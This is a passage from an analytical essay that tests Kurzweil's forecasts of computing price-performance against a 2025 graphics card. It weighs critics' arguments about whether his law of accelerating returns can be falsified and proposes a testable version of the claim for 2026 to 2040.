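or about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000. Before comparing this with a real processor, one has to decide what a calculation is. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward count calculations at the connections of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so 1.1 × 10¹⁷ of them correspond to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ ordinary calculations. He did not apply the allowance consistently, though, because he compared Blue Gene's ordinary arithmetic directly with the brain.

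Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that runs neural networks well, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. Its published ratings imply about 840 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each connection in a neural network needs one multiplication and one addition, so the card can do about 420 trillion connection calculations per second, or 210 trillion per $1,000. The table compares the card with the formula in three ways.

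| What counts as a calculation | RTX 5090, per $1,000 | Formula for 2026 | Formula is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit multiplication and addition together | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 500 times |
| Each 4-bit operation separately, including multiplications by zero that the card skips | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 65 times |
| One ordinary 32-bit operation, without the allowance | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20 times |

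The comparison favours Kurzweil because it uses the launch price, although shops have often charged much more, and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. His own latest figure, 135 billion per dollar, comes to 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, close to the first row. Even the most generous count is far below what the formula predicts.

By the first method, the formula passed the card's value in late 2017, so computing is about eight years behind schedule. Matching the capacity of one brain takes 48 of these cards, which cost about $95,000, against the $1,000 that Kurzweil forecast for 2023. Counting from the formula's value for 2000, price-performance has doubled about every year and a half, while the formula called for a doubling every year on average. Computing has kept getting much cheaper, as Kurzweil predicted, but more slowly than he forecast.

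This result shows that the claim about the rate can be falsified, so critics who point to the missed forecast cannot consistently call that claim unfalsifiable. They can still make that objection to a version of the argument without the rate, the dates and the nanotubes.

### Do gases obey a similar law?

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and similar laws are claims about how past rates of progress predict future ones, not physical laws. They said such laws hold until they fail. This is close to Popper's distinction between laws and trends.

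Most of Allen and Greaves's case against the Singularity is about software rather than computing hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and they expected none of these by 2045. AI Impacts commented that judging the argument would take comparable measures of progress. Hardware progress can be measured by price-performance, but brain science has no measure as well established.

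A week later, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay. On the question of laws, he compared technology to a gas. Physicists can't predict where a single molecule will be, but they can predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very accurately. He argued that individual projects are likewise unpredictable, but that the overall price-performance of computing follows a predictable path because so many projects compete.

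The analogy with gases explains how many unpredictable events can produce order, and it answers the objection that inventions are too haphazard to forecast. But gases are predictable because they contain so many molecules. When N independent events add up, the typical random variation in the total is about 1/√N of its size. That is less than a hundred-billionth for the 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but 10% for a hundred independent research projects.

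The chip industry may have few independent parts. Only three companies make the most advanced processors. When Intel's 10-nanometre generation arrived about three years late, TSMC's customers kept improving their chips, which broadly fits Kurzweil's argument. But all three companies buy their extreme ultraviolet printing machines from a single supplier, the Dutch firm ASML, and no competitor could make up for a long failure at ASML.

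Gases also show why the conditions matter. As nitrogen cools at ordinary pressure, its volume shrinks in proportion to its temperature, as the gas law predicts. At 77 kelvin (−196°C) it becomes a liquid and its volume falls to about 1/175 of what it was as a gas. Physicists can predict when this will happen because they know how the molecules attract one another. Kurzweil has no comparable theory of when his law will stop holding. The limit he accepts, the amount of computation that matter and energy can support, is too distant to help predict an earlier failure.

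### Who has to prove it?

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near and thought that technological change outside computing had slowed to a crawl. He considered the appeal to Moore's law the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously. He wrote that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely, but he saw no sign at the time that progress in computers was slowing noticeably. When he republished the review as *Singularity review repost* (2012), he saw no need to change much.

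Readers of the draft argued over the burden of proof. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil, wrote that anyone who expected a 100-year trend to slow down needed extraordinary evidence. A commenter called abb1 replied that the burden lay on Kurzweil's side. Kurzweil agrees that the trend must end some day, and abb1 saw no particular reason to expect another 30 years of it, since many things go on for centuries and then stop. When Emerson cited physicists' estimates of how much computation matter could support, abb1 called them speculative but much better than an appeal to the trend.

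A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 puts a number on the trend alone. If all that anyone knows about something is that it has lasted T years, and the present is a random moment in its life, the chance that it will last at least t more is

T / (T + t)

Under the rule, a trend that was 100 years old in 2005 had a 100/144, or 69%, chance of lasting until 2049. If the trend began with Nordhaus's break in 1944, the chance was 61/105, or 58%. Neither figure is high enough to justify demanding extraordinary evidence from people who doubt the trend will last. The rule also leaves out everything else people know, such as the size of atoms and the number of possible successor technologies in laboratories, which should change the estimate.

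Quiggin did what Popper asked of forecasters and named a condition on which the trend may depend, the elasticity of demand for computation. This compares the rise in the quantity people buy with the fall in its price. Kurzweil's money loop works only if the elasticity is above one, so that total spending rises as computing gets cheaper. In 2005 Quiggin judged it to be a little above one. Economists can measure it, so a fall below one would be a sign that the loop was failing, perhaps years before growth slowed.

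### Claims of inevitability

Kurzweil's wider statements are harder to test than his formula. In the 2005 book he wrote that the purpose of technological change is to spread order through the universe, and elsewhere he called the Singularity our destiny. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) argues that he treats the law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, and notes that his forecast of human rejuvenation by 2024 failed.

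Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, call this position "strong transformationalism". A weaker version, which they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, holds that technology will probably transform humanity if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. They argue that the main questions in the dispute, including whether innovation will keep growing exponentially, are "not liable to scientific proof". This is persuasive for a law that runs from the Big Bang to the end of the century, because there is no agreed way to measure progress over such a span, but much less so for the price of calculations over the next fifteen years.

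Sweeping laws of progress can sometimes be refuted. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress had not reached that rate by then.

The claims of Kurzweil's opponents are also hard to disprove. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it has passed 90%. Fisher and Severini note that Modis called the forecast notional and accepted that later data could change the curve. If an S-curve's ceiling can move whenever growth passes it, the curve is no easier to refute than an exponential whose next paradigm can arrive at any time. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long growth will take to level off.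 If so, neither can win the dispute without committing to a date.

### A version that could fail

Defenders of paradigm succession would have to set the measure, the period and the thresholds in advance to make the claim testable. The version below keeps the most important parts of Kurzweil's claim but requires less growth than he forecast.

- **Measure:** the number of 8-bit multiplications with addition per second that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars, on the best-value processor that ordinary customers can order. Testers time it on a fixed neural network and use the price shops actually charge.
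- **Period:** January 2026 to the end of 2040.
- **Growth:** the number rises at least 180-fold, which means doubling every two years on average.
- **No slowdown:** it at least triples in every five-year stretch.
- **Succession:** by the end of 2040, the best-value processor either uses switches other than silicon transistors or has at least ten layers of switches built on one chip.

The number format must stay fixed because much of the recent gain came from using simpler number formats. Timing a real network avoids the gap between rated and practical speed that Tuomi criticized. Starting from the RTX 5090's rating, a 180-fold rise would reach about 4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. The 2001 formula gives a far higher figure for 2040, about 2 × 10²², so nobody could blame a failure on an over-ambitious target. Tripling in five years matches the pace of the slowest decade since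 the Second World War in Nordhaus's data.

The succession condition matters because growth alone would not confirm Kurzweil's theory. If flat silicon supplied the whole 180-fold rise, no new paradigm would have taken over, and the engineers who predicted flat silicon's end would again have been too pessimistic. Chipmakers already plan processors with two layers of transistors, so the threshold has to be well above two layers. A new technology that raised price-performance only 50-fold would fail the growth condition, because Kurzweil's theory requires a successor that keeps up the pace. The no-slowdown condition could fail first, in January 2031, if $1,000 then buys less than three times as much computing as it did in January 2026.
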